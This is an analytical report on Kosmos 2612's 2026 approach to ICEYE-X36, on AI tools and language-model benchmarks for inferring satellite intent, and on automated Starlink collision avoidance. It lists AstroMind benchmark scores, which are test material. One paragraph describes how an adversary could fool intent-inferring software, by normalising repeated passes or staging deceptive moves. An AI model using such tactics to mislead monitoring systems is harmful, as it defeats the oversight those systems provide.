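All this took at least 174 to 180 m/s of delta-v, about two thirds of it for the plane change in May. The true figure may be higher, because several burns between two tracking updates look like one. Waiting probably saved a good deal more. Between mid-April and mid-May, before any large burn, the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge reduced the angle between the two orbital planes from about 3 degrees to 0.9 degrees. Buitrago Montenegro thinks this suggests the operators used the effect deliberately, but does not consider it proved.

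As with the earlier Russian approaches, no public evidence shows that onboard software chose the target or timed the burns. Burns were frequent during the approach and retreat, with signs of one in 11 of the 18 intervals between tracking updates from October 15 to 21. Onboard navigation would produce frequent corrections, but at a few centimeters per second, ground controllers could also have sent them.

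### Testing whether the approach was natural

Most people who saw the track assumed that Kosmos 2612 had approached on purpose. Buitrago Montenegro tested this assumption formally, using 1,354 sets of public orbital elements, the tracking data from which anyone can calculate a satellite's position. There were a little over three sets a day for each satellite.

The test began with the null hypothesis that neither satellite maneuvered and that natural forces alone brought them together. If so, calculating forward from the orbital elements published several days earlier, with no burns, should give roughly the positions that later elements showed. The standard calculation allows for air drag, so the null hypothesis included drift from drag.

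A mismatch matters only if it is larger than the usual prediction error, and public elements don't include accuracy estimates. Buitrago Montenegro therefore measured the error over periods without detected maneuvers, by calculating each satellite's position forward from one set of elements to the time of a later set and recording the distance between the two positions. For the distance between the two satellites, 95 percent of errors should fall below 0.44 km after six hours, 1.3 km after a day, 6.2 km after three days and 38 km after a week. The analysis rejected the null hypothesis only if the mismatch was more than three times that 95 percent level. In the 5,087 maneuver-free comparisons, the largest mismatch was 2.25 times that level.

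To find out which satellite was responsible for the approach, Buitrago Montenegro removed one satellite's maneuvers at a time and left the other on its observed path. If an approach depended on a satellite's burns, removing them should put that satellite in the wrong place for the approach to happen.

| Days before the closest approach | Separation if neither satellite had maneuvered after that | Mismatch without Kosmos 2612's maneuvers, as a multiple of its error | Mismatch without X36's maneuvers, as a multiple of its error |
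|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.04 km | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.48 | 4 km | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.08 | 659 km | 367 | 0.2 |
| 3.21 | 345 km | 96 | 0.1 |
| 5.33 | 342 km | 32 | 0.4 |
| 7.33 | 1,564 km | 65 | 0.3 |
| 10.35 | 1,646 km | 29 | 1.2 |

The first two rows check the method, because Kosmos 2612 was already beside X36 by then and the calculation correctly predicted that it would stay there. Predictions from three and five days out put the two satellites more than 300 km apart and never within 5 km of each other. The 659 km in the third row comes from elements for Kosmos 2612 in the middle of its approach. Without the burns that stopped it, it would have passed X36 and kept going. The retreat also needed burns, because on the orbits given by the latest elements before the closest approach, the pair would have stayed together for days longer.

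Buitrago Montenegro tried 18 combinations of error threshold, distance limit and error percentile, and in all of them the approach required maneuvers by Kosmos 2612 and none by X36.

Buitrago Montenegro also tested whether the procedure would find a deliberate approach where there was none. It classed neither of the two passes at about 55 km earlier in October as a sustained approach, and it gave the right answer for seven simulated encounters, four natural and three caused by one satellite. Both real passes involve the same two satellites, and the simulated data were less noisy than real orbital elements, so the method's false-alarm rate is still unknown.

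Buitrago Montenegro also discloses changing two of the three decision rules after seeing the first results. Under the original rules, the analysis showed that the approach needed maneuvers but could not attribute them to either satellite. One rule required a clear result even from predictions whose error was larger than the distances they were meant to compare. The other counted any sign of a burn, and the detector had flagged tiny changes in X36's orbit that were probably noise. The new rules dropped those predictions and added the test that removes one satellite's maneuvers at a time.

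Changing a test after seeing the result makes it easier to get the expected answer, and Buitrago Montenegro accepts that the attribution is weaker than one made under rules fixed beforehand. The change probably did little harm here. Kosmos 2612 moved up and down by nearly 50 km, while the largest apparent change in X36's speed over seven months was 0.68 m/s, and the difference is clear without a statistical rule. Both verdicts and the code are public, so others can check them.

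### The limits of public orbital elements

FPRI's *The Cosmos-ICEYE Incident* (2026) notes that published figures for the closest distance range from 500 m down to 26 m. The smallest is the least reliable. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) took it from the website Orbital Radar, which calculates distances by projecting the latest public orbital elements forward. Buitrago Montenegro's calculation from the same kind of data gave 39 m, with an error of up to 750 m. Because of that error, the calculation supports only a separation below 0.79 km with 95 percent confidence, which is consistent with a true distance of either 26 m or 600 m.

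The time of the closest approach is uncertain for the same reason. Meduza's *Russia is escalating its confrontation with the West in orbit* (2026) quotes the astronomer Marco Langbroek, who put it at 01:35 UTC on October 18, with the satellites between 26 and 470 m apart. Buitrago Montenegro put it at 06:33 and calculated a distance of 650 m for 01:35. The satellites were moving so slowly relative to each other that small errors in the orbital elements could shift the calculated time of closest approach by hours.

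Better evidence comes from observers with their own instruments. LeoLabs estimated a distance of about 500 m during part of the encounter. The imaging company Vantor photographed Kosmos 2612 just over 1 km from X36, according to Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), though the photograph may not show the closest approach. A much smaller figure had already spread. In Daily Baltic's *Kadastik says Russian satellite’s approach to Finnish spacecraft was deliberate provocation* (2026), the Estonian politician and physicist Mario Kadastik states as fact that Russia "parked their satellite a few dozen metres away".

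Contact between the satellites is even harder to check. A bump at 0.08 m/s might have changed X36's speed by less than the noise in its orbital elements, so public tracking could easily have missed it. Nobody has reported contact or damage, but only ICEYE could say for certain whether there was any.

Orbital data also cannot show whether ICEYE consented, because an approach it had agreed to would have left the same track. X36's failure to move away does not prove that it consented, since the operators may not have known in time, wanted to save propellant or judged that staying put was safer. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* calls the approach "nonconsensual". The war and the American protests make that very probably right, but the track provides no further evidence for it.

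Outsiders could do this work only because the American catalog includes orbital elements for both satellites. The catalog omits some objects for national security reasons.

### What the governments and ICEYE said

The governments said little at first. On October 16 and 17 the Pentagon and ICEYE declined to comment to Novelly. ICEYE had also declined to comment on the maneuvers in the spring. The Ukrainian official told Novelly that Ukraine's military was unaware of the latest moves, although it had received word of similar ones in spring and summer. In *Space Force chief* (Harper 2026), General Schiess of the Space Force says that American forces tracked the situation and kept the commander of US Space Command informed.

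Washington publicly accused Russia on October 21. *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that American officials at the United Nations blamed Moscow for deliberately moving the satellite "dangerously" close. *US Government Accuses Russian Spacecraft of "Threatening Behavior" and Orbital "Weapons Operations"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno wrote on social media that the behavior was threatening and "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations". That phrase is weaker than it sounds, because the same track would also be consistent with an inspection.

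Vorontsov, the diplomat who had issued the 2022 warning, responded for Russia, dismissing the "absurd accusations" and complaining of "loudspeaker diplomacy". Russian state media described X36's work more openly. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Российский военный спутник "Космос-2612" догнал аппарат ICEYE-X36, который шпионит для Украины* (2026) says in its headline that Kosmos 2612 caught up with a satellite "that spies for Ukraine". The article also acknowledges that errors in public data make the exact distance hard to establish.

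Press coverage contains no statement from the Finnish government, though it may have made one. The United States had the more obvious reason to protest because X36 is registered there. No one has reported direct contact between American and Russian officials while the satellites were close together, though they may have talked privately. The public exchange began three days after the closest approach, when Kosmos 2612 had already withdrawn.

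### What was the approach for?

Many observers think the approach was a signal. Schiess sees it as a way to "message to others" that Russia has a capability. An unnamed expert cited in Eckel's *Star Wars* saw potential hostile intent but still thought the Russians were signaling. *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall 2026) cites another expert, who called the approach a display of prowess that Ukraine could not answer. The circumstances fit this explanation, since Russia had threatened satellites of this kind, anyone could follow the approach, and Kosmos 2612 left without causing any known damage. However, Schiess has an interest in this explanation, because he used the incident to argue that the Space Force must be able to defend American satellites.

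Suess, writing between the May maneuvers and the October approach, doubted that Russia would use up so much fuel on four new satellites merely to intimidate. But a threat can be more convincing when it uses up fuel that Russia would otherwise save. Wilkins reports that Russian officials described the operation as a way to counter Western intelligence sharing with Ukraine. That would nearly settle the question of Russia's motive, but his source is a Russian television channel, and the description fits poorly with Vorontsov's denial.

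Russia may also have been gathering intelligence. Suess thought it was unlikely to want pictures of a commercial satellite whose capabilities are public, and more likely to want to intercept or jam X36's signals. Getting close would help with interception. X36 sends its data down towards the ground, so a satellite trailing it at the same height is outside the main beam and can pick up only what leaks sideways. That leakage is 2,500 times stronger at 1 km than at 50 km. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, though. Nobody outside Russia knows whether Kosmos 2612 carries a suitable receiver or jammer, and ICEYE has not reported any interference.

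The approach could also have been a rehearsal for an attack. Robert Lansing Institute's *Russia Tests the Limits of Space Deterrence* (2026) suggests that Moscow may be moving from observing Western satellites to testing whether it can physically disable them. According to Space Scout, Russia was probably demonstrating that it could deliver a weapon to a Western target. Kosmos 2612 matched X36's orbital plane, waited, closed in, held its position and withdrew. An inspector would need to do all of this, and a co-orbital attacker would need to do all of it except withdraw. The argument for a rehearsal therefore rests mostly on Russia's earlier release of fast objects from other Kosmos satellites and on its choice of target.

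The best explanation for the approach is probably that it was both a signal and a rehearsal. Researchers have proposed methods for inferring intent from a satellite's maneuvers, but Buitrago Montenegro did not apply them.

The most alarming possibility was that Russia was preparing a real attack. Li (2026) raised it in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* on October 15, while Kosmos 2612 was still hundreds of kilometers from X36, and warned that Russia might be betting on a weak Western response. Suess had made a similar point, partly because she thought X36 did not belong to an American entity. X36 does belong to one, so an attack would have been riskier than she supposed.

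Kosmos 2612's departure is evidence against an attack planned for October, though leaders in Moscow might have been keeping the option open and decided against using it. It is weaker evidence against a later attack, because the companion satellites were still roughly in X36's plane in late October and Kosmos 2612 had only gone back to about where it started. It had waited 454 km behind X36 before closing in within two days, and on October 27 it was 494 km behind.

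## Can AI tell a hostile approach from a harmless one?

Outsiders could show that Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 on purpose, but not why. Armed forces want software to help work out the reason for such an approach, preferably while it is still under way. This is part of space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit and judging what they are doing and why. General Hague of the Space Force, quoted in Aerospace America's *Space Force seeks more innovations to characterize space threats, general says*, says that space domain awareness today "is about understanding intent".

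Software could be used to detect that a satellite has maneuvered, learn its normal behavior, predict where it will go next, and infer what its operator intends. Each successive task is harder, and there is less evidence that software can do it.

### Detecting a maneuver

Tracking programs look for burns much as Buitrago Montenegro did, by comparing a satellite's observed position with where it would be if it were coasting. They usually work from raw measurements, such as distances measured by radar or directions measured by telescope, rather than from public orbital elements.

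Small burns are hard to tell from noise. Han, Choi and Kong (2026), in *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, simulated four telescopes in low orbit taking measurements of a GEO satellite every minute. Their software blends two calculations, one for a coasting satellite and one for a maneuvering satellite, and adjusts their weights as measurements arrive. A separate calculation always assumes coasting, so it stays sensitive to a small burn that the blended estimate would gradually absorb.

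| Size of burn | Along the direction of travel: detected, median delay | Out of the orbital plane: detected, median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 12%, 210 minutes | 36%, 103 minutes |
| 1 m/s | 80%, 107 minutes | 98%, 42 minutes |
| 3 m/s | 100%, 9 minutes | 98%, 9 minutes |
| 10 m/s | 100%, 4 minutes | 100%, 4 minutes |

The software rarely detected burns of 0.3 m/s or less, and the final corrections of a close approach can be much smaller. Ground telescopes can detect GEO burns of a few centimeters per second, but only after tracking the satellite again, which may be hours or days later.

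The software also falsely detected a burn in 3.2 percent of 500 simulated runs that had none. Each run covered about six hours, so a network watching 500 satellites around the clock would get about 60 false detections a day at that rate. For a 1 m/s burn along the direction of travel, a more sensitive setting cut the detection delay from 107 minutes to 52. In a set of 50 runs, that setting also raised the share with false detections from 2 to 22 percent.

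### Learning a satellite's habits

Analysts call a satellite's usual routine its pattern of life. In GEO, a satellite with electric thrusters may correct its position twice a day, while one with chemical thrusters does so every week or two. Thomas Roberts, then at MIT, told Breaking Defense that observations go back far enough for software to learn what is abnormal for a particular satellite. Existing systems rely on rules written by experts. Ye, Zhu and colleagues say in *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* (2024) that these rules scale poorly as the number of satellites grows.

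*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition in which the US Air Force and MIT tested programs that find and classify changes in how satellites move. The data consisted of 2,402 GEO satellite histories, each covering six months at two-hour intervals. Experts had marked when each satellite began to drift, changed its drift or started holding its position, along with the type of propulsion.

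The organizers scored programs from 0 to 1, with a measure that penalizes missed changes more than false alarms. The winner scored 0.95 on the public test and 0.81 on a hidden one. Much of the drop is probably because the hidden test relied more on real satellite tracks, which are noisier and more varied than simulated ones. Real satellites supplied 372 of the 502 hidden histories but only about 30 of the 1,900 public ones.

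Other programs look for any departure from routine. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) describes a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs the orbital elements of Russian satellites. If it reconstructs new data badly, the satellite is probably doing something unusual. The method is meant to spot changes in orbit that come before military action on the ground.

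Unusual behavior is an unreliable sign of hostility. A failing satellite may move strangely, while Luch has parked beside so many satellites that another approach, even a hostile one, would fit its pattern. A new satellite has no past pattern to compare its behavior with. Kosmos 2612 had been in orbit for only about a month when it began moving into ICEYE-X36's orbital plane.

### Predicting where a satellite will go

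Forecasters can predict a coasting satellite's path mostly from physics. If the satellite can maneuver, they also have to anticipate its operator's decisions, and even a small burn can have a large effect. A burn along the direction of travel makes a satellite drift from where it would have been at about three times the burn's delta-v, so a 1 m/s burn puts it about 260 km away after a day. That is why forecasts that assumed no burns missed Kosmos 2612's approach by hundreds of kilometers.

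*GURU* (2026) describes OrbitGuard, a service that condenses historical orbital records and uses a learned model to predict what each object will do. Because such forecasts rely on past behavior, they should work best for satellites with steady routines and worst when an operator changes plans.

In *Space Objects Maneuvering Prediction via Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Doerr and Linares proposed inferring a satellite's apparent goal from its movements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program finds behavior that earns a given reward. The inverse method estimates the reward from observed behavior, and the program can then use that estimate to predict further moves. According to DefenseScoop, Slingshot Aerospace uses this method in Agatha, a system that identifies satellites behaving oddly and suggests possible reasons.

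Several goals can explain the same moves, as with Kosmos 2612. A program could predict every step correctly and still fail to distinguish an inspector from an attacker.

### Inferring intent from an approach

One early attempt to infer intent is a 2022 conference paper by Kelecy and colleagues, "Predicted intent inferred from real-time rendezvous and proximity behavior", which Buitrago Montenegro cites. *Developments for the Characterization of Spacecraft Proximity Operations* (2024), a Virginia Tech thesis, uses a Bayesian network to combine evidence about relative motion, the vehicles and their surroundings into a probability for each possible intent. Someone has to estimate how strongly each piece of evidence points to an attack, with little experience to base the estimate on.

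*Hostile Intent* (2026), a report on U.S. Space Command's website, treats the probabilities of collision, jamming, grappling and directed energy separately. This makes sense because jamming and grappling need different equipment and work at different distances.

*PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) tested how much the motion alone reveals. For each pair of satellites, the program uses two weeks of public orbital elements to calculate hourly how fast the distance between the two is changing, their relative speed, and the angle between their orbital planes. It leaves out the distance itself because an attacker could choose a distance that looks routine. A neural network then checks the results for an approach followed by a matching retreat.

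The program scored all 11 real approaches in the test higher than 82 routine cases, which included station-keeping burns and neighboring Starlink satellites. It did much worse with TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that fly in formation as little as 120 m apart. It scored an approach higher than a stretch of the German formation only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Every other method Kwon and Yoon tried was also near chance. They conclude that only the purpose of the mission distinguishes the approaches from the formation flying, and that the motion data do not contain that purpose.

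### The AstroMind benchmark

If a spacecraft's motion does not reveal its purpose, other information might. Language models can read news reports, operators' statements and intelligence summaries alongside orbital data. The benchmark *AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether such models can work out why a spacecraft moved.

Each of the 133 scenarios begins with a simulated orbit that includes the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge, air drag and any engine burns. The researchers adjusted the simulations to match real measurements from the ground, then degraded the data by adding errors of 1 to 10 arcseconds in direction or 1 to 10 m in distance, timing errors, and gaps for periods when the satellite was out of view of every station. They also wrote accompanying reports, some of them contradictory, ranging from official statements to social media rumors.

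The benchmark has 399 questions. In 66 of them, the model infers the purpose of a maneuver, such as holding position, approaching for a rendezvous or attacking. In 241, it estimates a physical quantity, such as the delta-v of a burn. In the other 92, it judges how serious a threat the behavior poses. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, helped grade the free-text answers.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Intent: correct | Threat: correct | Median error in physical estimates | Estimates scored, of 241 |
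|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4) | 26% | 26% | 100% | 115 |
| Mistral-v0.1 (7) | 14% | 20% | 100% | 99 |
| Llama-3 (8) | 20% | 18% | 99% | 125 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 38% | 45% | 5% | 85 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 65% | 59% | 1% | 136 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 57% | 47% | 85% | 135 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 68% | 49% | 0.5% | 111 |
| QwQ (32) | 56% | 67% | 0% | 60 |

No model did best at everything, and the small differences in scores mean little. The larger Qwen3 and GPT-OSS probably each answered 42 intent questions correctly, with Qwen3 scoring higher only because the grading left out questions a model failed to answer.

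The weakest models got the physics almost entirely wrong, and Mistral and Llama-3 did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions about intent. The larger Gemma-3 model often named the right purpose even though its estimates of physical quantities were off by 85 percent, so it may have relied on the written reports more than on the orbit. QwQ's median error of zero is misleading, because the grader could extract only 60 of its estimates and QwQ often seems to have repeated numbers from the scenario. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at such length that it ran out of space and answered only 99 of the 399 questions.

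The researchers also told the three 8-billion-parameter models to plan their calculations, check units and review the result. These instructions cut Qwen3's median calculation error from 5 to 1.6 percent but raised its score for judging intent only from 38.1 to 38.5 percent.

Liu and colleagues chose small models with satellites' onboard computers in mind. An analyst on the ground could use a far larger and more capable model, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best AI of late 2026 could do. The benchmark also leaves out deliberate deception. No human experts took it, so nobody knows whether 68 percent is better or worse than a trained analyst would score.

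### Why hostile approaches are hard to learn

No attack by a co-orbital weapon on another country's satellite has been publicly confirmed, so researchers have no real attacks to train a model on. Kwon and Yoon used 11 real cases, all involving Russian satellites and none ending in an attack, and added 100 simulated approaches. One competing neural network got the highest overall score by learning to recognize the simulator's output, but it did worst of the four networks on the real approaches.

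People also have to decide which examples to call hostile. Kwon and Yoon label their 11 cases adversarial but describe them as approaches between Russian inspector satellites, which suggests that Russia owned both satellites in at least some of them. They also ran the program on Shijian-21's 2022 approach to a dead BeiDou satellite, which scored higher than 89 percent of the test cases. China was towing away its own satellite, so the result would have been a false alarm if used as a warning of hostile intent. Kwon and Yoon count it as a success because a program built around Russian approaches had recognized a Chinese one.

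Different countries may label the same approach differently. According to Weeden, Russian sources found some GSSAP approaches hard to distinguish from hostile maneuvers, while American analysts would presumably label them inspections. Classifiers trained on Russian and American labels could therefore classify the same track in opposite ways.

Gaps in tracking make it even harder to tell a hostile approach from a harmless one. Sparse public data can make several burns look like one, as may have happened with Kosmos 2612, and even ground-based military telescopes lose sight of satellites in the Earth's shadow.

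An adversary can also try to fool the software. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically how an actor can choose its moves to mislead an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer its goals. In orbit, an operator could pass a target at 100 km every few weeks until the software classified the passes as normal. It could also stage harmless moves that look threatening, so that the other side wastes propellant or stops trusting its alarms. In *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a call for research, MIT Lincoln Laboratory asks for threat analysis that can withstand poisoned data, degraded sensors and obfuscation.

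### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 in 1,000 close approaches is hostile, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Nobody knows the real figures. In 100,000 approaches, the results would be:

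| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5 percent, would be right. If a share p of approaches is hostile, and the classifier flags a share s of the hostile approaches and a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is right is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). Catching every hostile approach would raise that chance from 4.5 percent to only 4.8 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to almost half.

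The published tests are too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. *PairWatch* raised no false alarms in 82 routine cases, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 percent. Kwon and Yoon estimate that one scan of low Earth orbit would cover about 60,000 pairs of satellites, so even a 2 percent rate would produce about 1,200 false alarms per scan.

An alarm can still be a good reason for a second check. In the example, an approach that sets off the alarm is about 45 times more likely to be hostile than the average approach. If a second check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, an approach that set off both alarms would be hostile about 69 percent of the time. Two programs that analyze the same track would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with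 RF Signal Features* (2025), for example, combines orbital data with signs of trouble in radio links, though few large datasets contain both.

A crisis could change these figures in either direction. An attack would be more likely, so each alarm would be more credible. But armed forces would also move more satellites to inspect rivals or protect their own, so a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime might no longer apply.

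### Software in military use

Analysts still classify intent largely by hand, which is slow and open to ambiguity, according to He, Brown and colleagues (2025). The US Space Force wants to speed up this work with Kronos, a system that combines its intelligence and command tools. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from Lab to Operations Faster*, the National Space Defense Center and the multinational Combined Space Operations Center already use Kronos.

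In February 2026, the manager responsible for Kronos said his team would spend the next 18 months adding tools from companies and a Space Force software laboratory in Colorado. Major Sean Allen, who leads the laboratory, saw room for automated workflows that include assessments of hostile intent and "aid the human" in interpreting the data. Aerospace America later reported that the laboratory had paused its program for companies after March and would not resume it before the summer.

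In *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026), Allen says that predictions about intent could be "sped up 10x or 100x", and that automated tools could then begin recommending courses of action. He gives no figure for accuracy, and if the error rate stays the same, faster predictions would only produce false alarms sooner. American allies are buying similar tools. The tracking company LeoLabs says that several countries in Europe and Asia already use its Delta system to detect and characterize unusual behavior (Erwin, 2026, *The AI race to decode activity in orbit*).

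### Does more awareness calm a crisis?

The traditional view is that warning sensors help leaders judge whether an attack is real. CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?* explains that the radars, satellites and underwater microphones of the Cold War detected attacks without intruding on the other side, gave leaders more time to decide, and helped them recognize false alarms.

The essay argues that newer systems can have the opposite effect. Gathering the information may itself be provocative, as when one country sends an inspector satellite to find out what another's satellite is doing. Leaders may also get so much information that they freeze, or wait too long for a final piece of evidence. And a system that predicts an attack gives them a reason to act first, even though the prediction may be wrong or rest on false data that an adversary planted.

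These cases are mostly hypothetical and concern surveillance in general, so they show how awareness could cause escalation but not how often it would. Still, the distinction between detecting and predicting is useful in orbit. Both sides can check a report that a satellite fired its engine at a certain time, but a report that the satellite is 80 percent likely to be hostile is a judgment. The number can make that judgment look more certain than it is. Maneuver detection and pattern-of-life tools are therefore more likely than intent scores to calm a crisis, especially if whoever receives a score has only minutes to act.

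The best reply to the essay's argument is that fast, shared data can reveal an innocent explanation before anyone acts. Commercial tracking companies can publish what they see, while military data are often secret. In early 2022, according to SpaceNews, ExoAnalytic Solutions released data showing Shijian-21 docking with the dead navigation satellite. Anyone could see that the dead satellite was China's own, which eased one worry, though the docking raised another.

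Operators could also share their satellites' routines in advance. An article by Johnson, Roberts and Weeden in the US Air Force journal Aether lists this among four ways to make unwanted close approaches less likely to cause escalation. An operator who knows that a nearby satellite corrects its orbit every two weeks is less likely to be alarmed when it does.

Sharing helps less when operators want to keep a mission secret, as those of inspection satellites often do. Moscow and Beijing would also have little reason to trust tracks from American companies that publicize Russian and Chinese maneuvers but not American ones. Tracks confirmed by sensors in several countries would be harder to dismiss.

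## Could an automatic collision-avoidance maneuver be mistaken for a threat?

Anyone watching for hostile approaches has to distinguish them from many harmless burns. Satellites in Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet constellation, made 207,152 burns to avoid collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,100 a day, according to the report that SpaceX (2026) filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Software plans these burns, and some take place near Chinese military satellites.

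### How Starlink avoids collisions

To keep its more than 11,000 Starlink satellites clear of other objects, SpaceX needs to know where those objects are going. The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron catalogs objects in orbit and screens them for conjunctions, or close approaches, every eight hours. Operators can help by uploading ephemerides, predictions of where their own satellites will be. SpaceX also gets data from nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras its satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, these cameras record passing objects about 30 million times a day, and the company can screen the results for conjunctions within minutes.

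For each conjunction, software estimates the probability of a collision from the predicted miss distance d, the uncertainty in that distance, and the sum of the two satellites' radii, R. If the typical error σ is the same in every direction, the probability is roughly (R²/2σ²)·e^(−d²/2σ²). If R is 10 m, d is 1 km and σ is 300 m, the probability is about 2 in a million.

The industry's usual threshold for moving a satellite is a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX's is 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times as cautious, so Starlink satellites move to avoid risks that most operators would ignore. SpaceX also moves satellites if the miss distance is too small. This caution helps explain why Starlink satellites make so many avoidance burns. First-generation satellites average 36 each per year, and second-generation satellites average 46. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision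 almost weekly* (2026) puts the total for the previous six months at 148,696.

SpaceX told the FCC in 2021 that its satellites assess collision risks and plan maneuvers without human input, though people oversee them. The onboard system follows a preset rule.

An early avoidance maneuver can be tiny, since a burn of 1 cm/s along the direction of travel, made twelve hours ahead, moves a satellite about 1.3 km. SpaceX publishes updated paths for its satellites every hour, which lets other operators check their own plans against them.

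The system occasionally fails to reduce the risk of collision as far as intended. SpaceX reported 22 such cases in the same six months. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were late or poor, and one of those objects was a maneuvering Russian satellite whose operator had not shared an ephemeris. The other three happened because the American website that distributes conjunction warnings was down.

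### How other operators do it

Many operators still handle conjunctions by hand. They receive a warning, decide whether the risk is high enough to act on, and try to reach the other operator by phone or email. Excluding maneuvers made under its standing agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 by other operators' satellites to avoid Starlink satellites.

Much less is public about Chinese constellations, including whether a person approves each burn. That question will matter more as the constellations grow, and one Chinese company, SpaceSail, plans more than 10,000 satellites. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) describes a SpaceX chart that also lists some American, European and Japanese operators as withholding data. Starlink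 satellites encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and only about half of those satellites' operators shared planned paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

These figures come from SpaceX, which wants its competitors to disclose more and has no comparable reports from them. Its criticism is still plausible, because an operator cannot plan around a maneuver it doesn't know about.

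### When both satellites move

The Aerospace Corporation (2023) compares two satellites on a collision course to ships approaching each other in fog at night, with broken radios and captains who must find each other's email addresses before they can communicate. The ships may still collide if both captains turn.

Suppose satellites A and B are at the same altitude, in orbital planes that cross at right angles, and will reach the crossing point at the same moment. Twelve hours beforehand, A makes a forward burn of 1 cm/s. This puts A in a slightly higher, slower orbit, so it arrives about 0.17 seconds late and misses B by about 0.9 km. But if B makes the same burn at the same time, B is also 0.17 seconds late, and they collide. Each satellite's software had checked its new path against the other's old one and found it safe.

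| | B stays on course | B burns forward | B burns backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays on course | Collision | 0.9 km apart | 0.9 km apart |
| A burns forward | 0.9 km apart | Collision | 1.8 km apart |
| A burns backward | 0.9 km apart | 1.8 km apart | Collision |

Real burns would rarely match this exactly. But if the two burns leave the satellites closer together than the tracking error, the collision risk returns, and there may be little time for another maneuver.

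A right-of-way rule solves the problem by keeping one satellite on course. Under a 2021 agreement described in Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* (2021), Starlink satellites move and NASA's stay put. SpaceNews reports that the Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, has proposed a more general rule that if only one of two maneuverable satellites has automated avoidance, that one should move. Operators can also decide case by case which satellite moves. In October 2025, China's space agency told NASA to hold still while a Chinese satellite maneuvered. A NASA official quoted in Space4Peace's *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* said this had never happened before.

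Sharing plans works too, as long as the operators don't all react at once. If A publishes its new path first, B can see that the danger has passed and do nothing, but if both publish new paths at the same time and both respond, their maneuvers could cancel out again. SpaceX avoids this by giving operators whose satellites pass through Starlink's altitudes the first chance to move, well before the conjunction. The Starlink satellite moves later if the risk is still too high.

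The Space Safety Coalition's rule has a gap when both satellites have automated avoidance, because they then need special coordination. An encounter between a Starlink satellite and one from a Chinese constellation with similar software would fall into this gap. *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) argues that automated avoidance leaves no time for the consultations that the Outer Space Treaty requires. But operators can predict most conjunctions hours or days ahead, which gives them time to agree on who moves.

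### The Starlink satellites near China's space station

In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice forced its crewed space station, Tiangong, to move. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes China's note and the American reply.

According to China, Starlink-1095 descended from about 555 km to about 382 km between May 16 and June 24, 2021, and stayed there. On July 1, China's space station moved to avoid it. On October 21, the station moved again to avoid Starlink-2305, which was maneuvering continuously. The Chinese controllers did not know how the satellite planned to maneuver and found the errors in its predicted orbit hard to assess.

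The United States replied on January 28, 2022, that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency warning was needed. It said it would have notified China's designated contact directly if the risk had been significant. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American entity before the complaint.

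China's foreign ministry said its officials had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no reply. In late February, Space Command told Breaking Defense that it was still waiting for a direct response from China. Both statements could be true if the emails went to the wrong address. SpaceX may have passed on a warning, since one of its vice presidents, Bill Gerstenmaier, had said in November that the company gave the State Department information about close approaches, though he didn't know what happened to it afterwards. Neither government has said that a warning reached the other before either pass.

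The astronomer Jonathan McDowell used public orbital elements to confirm both close passes. He calculated that Starlink-2305 would have come within 1 km of the station if the station had not moved. The Space Review found this hard to reconcile with the American reply, because NASA considers moving the International Space Station when an object is expected to enter a box around it measuring 50 by 50 by 4 km.

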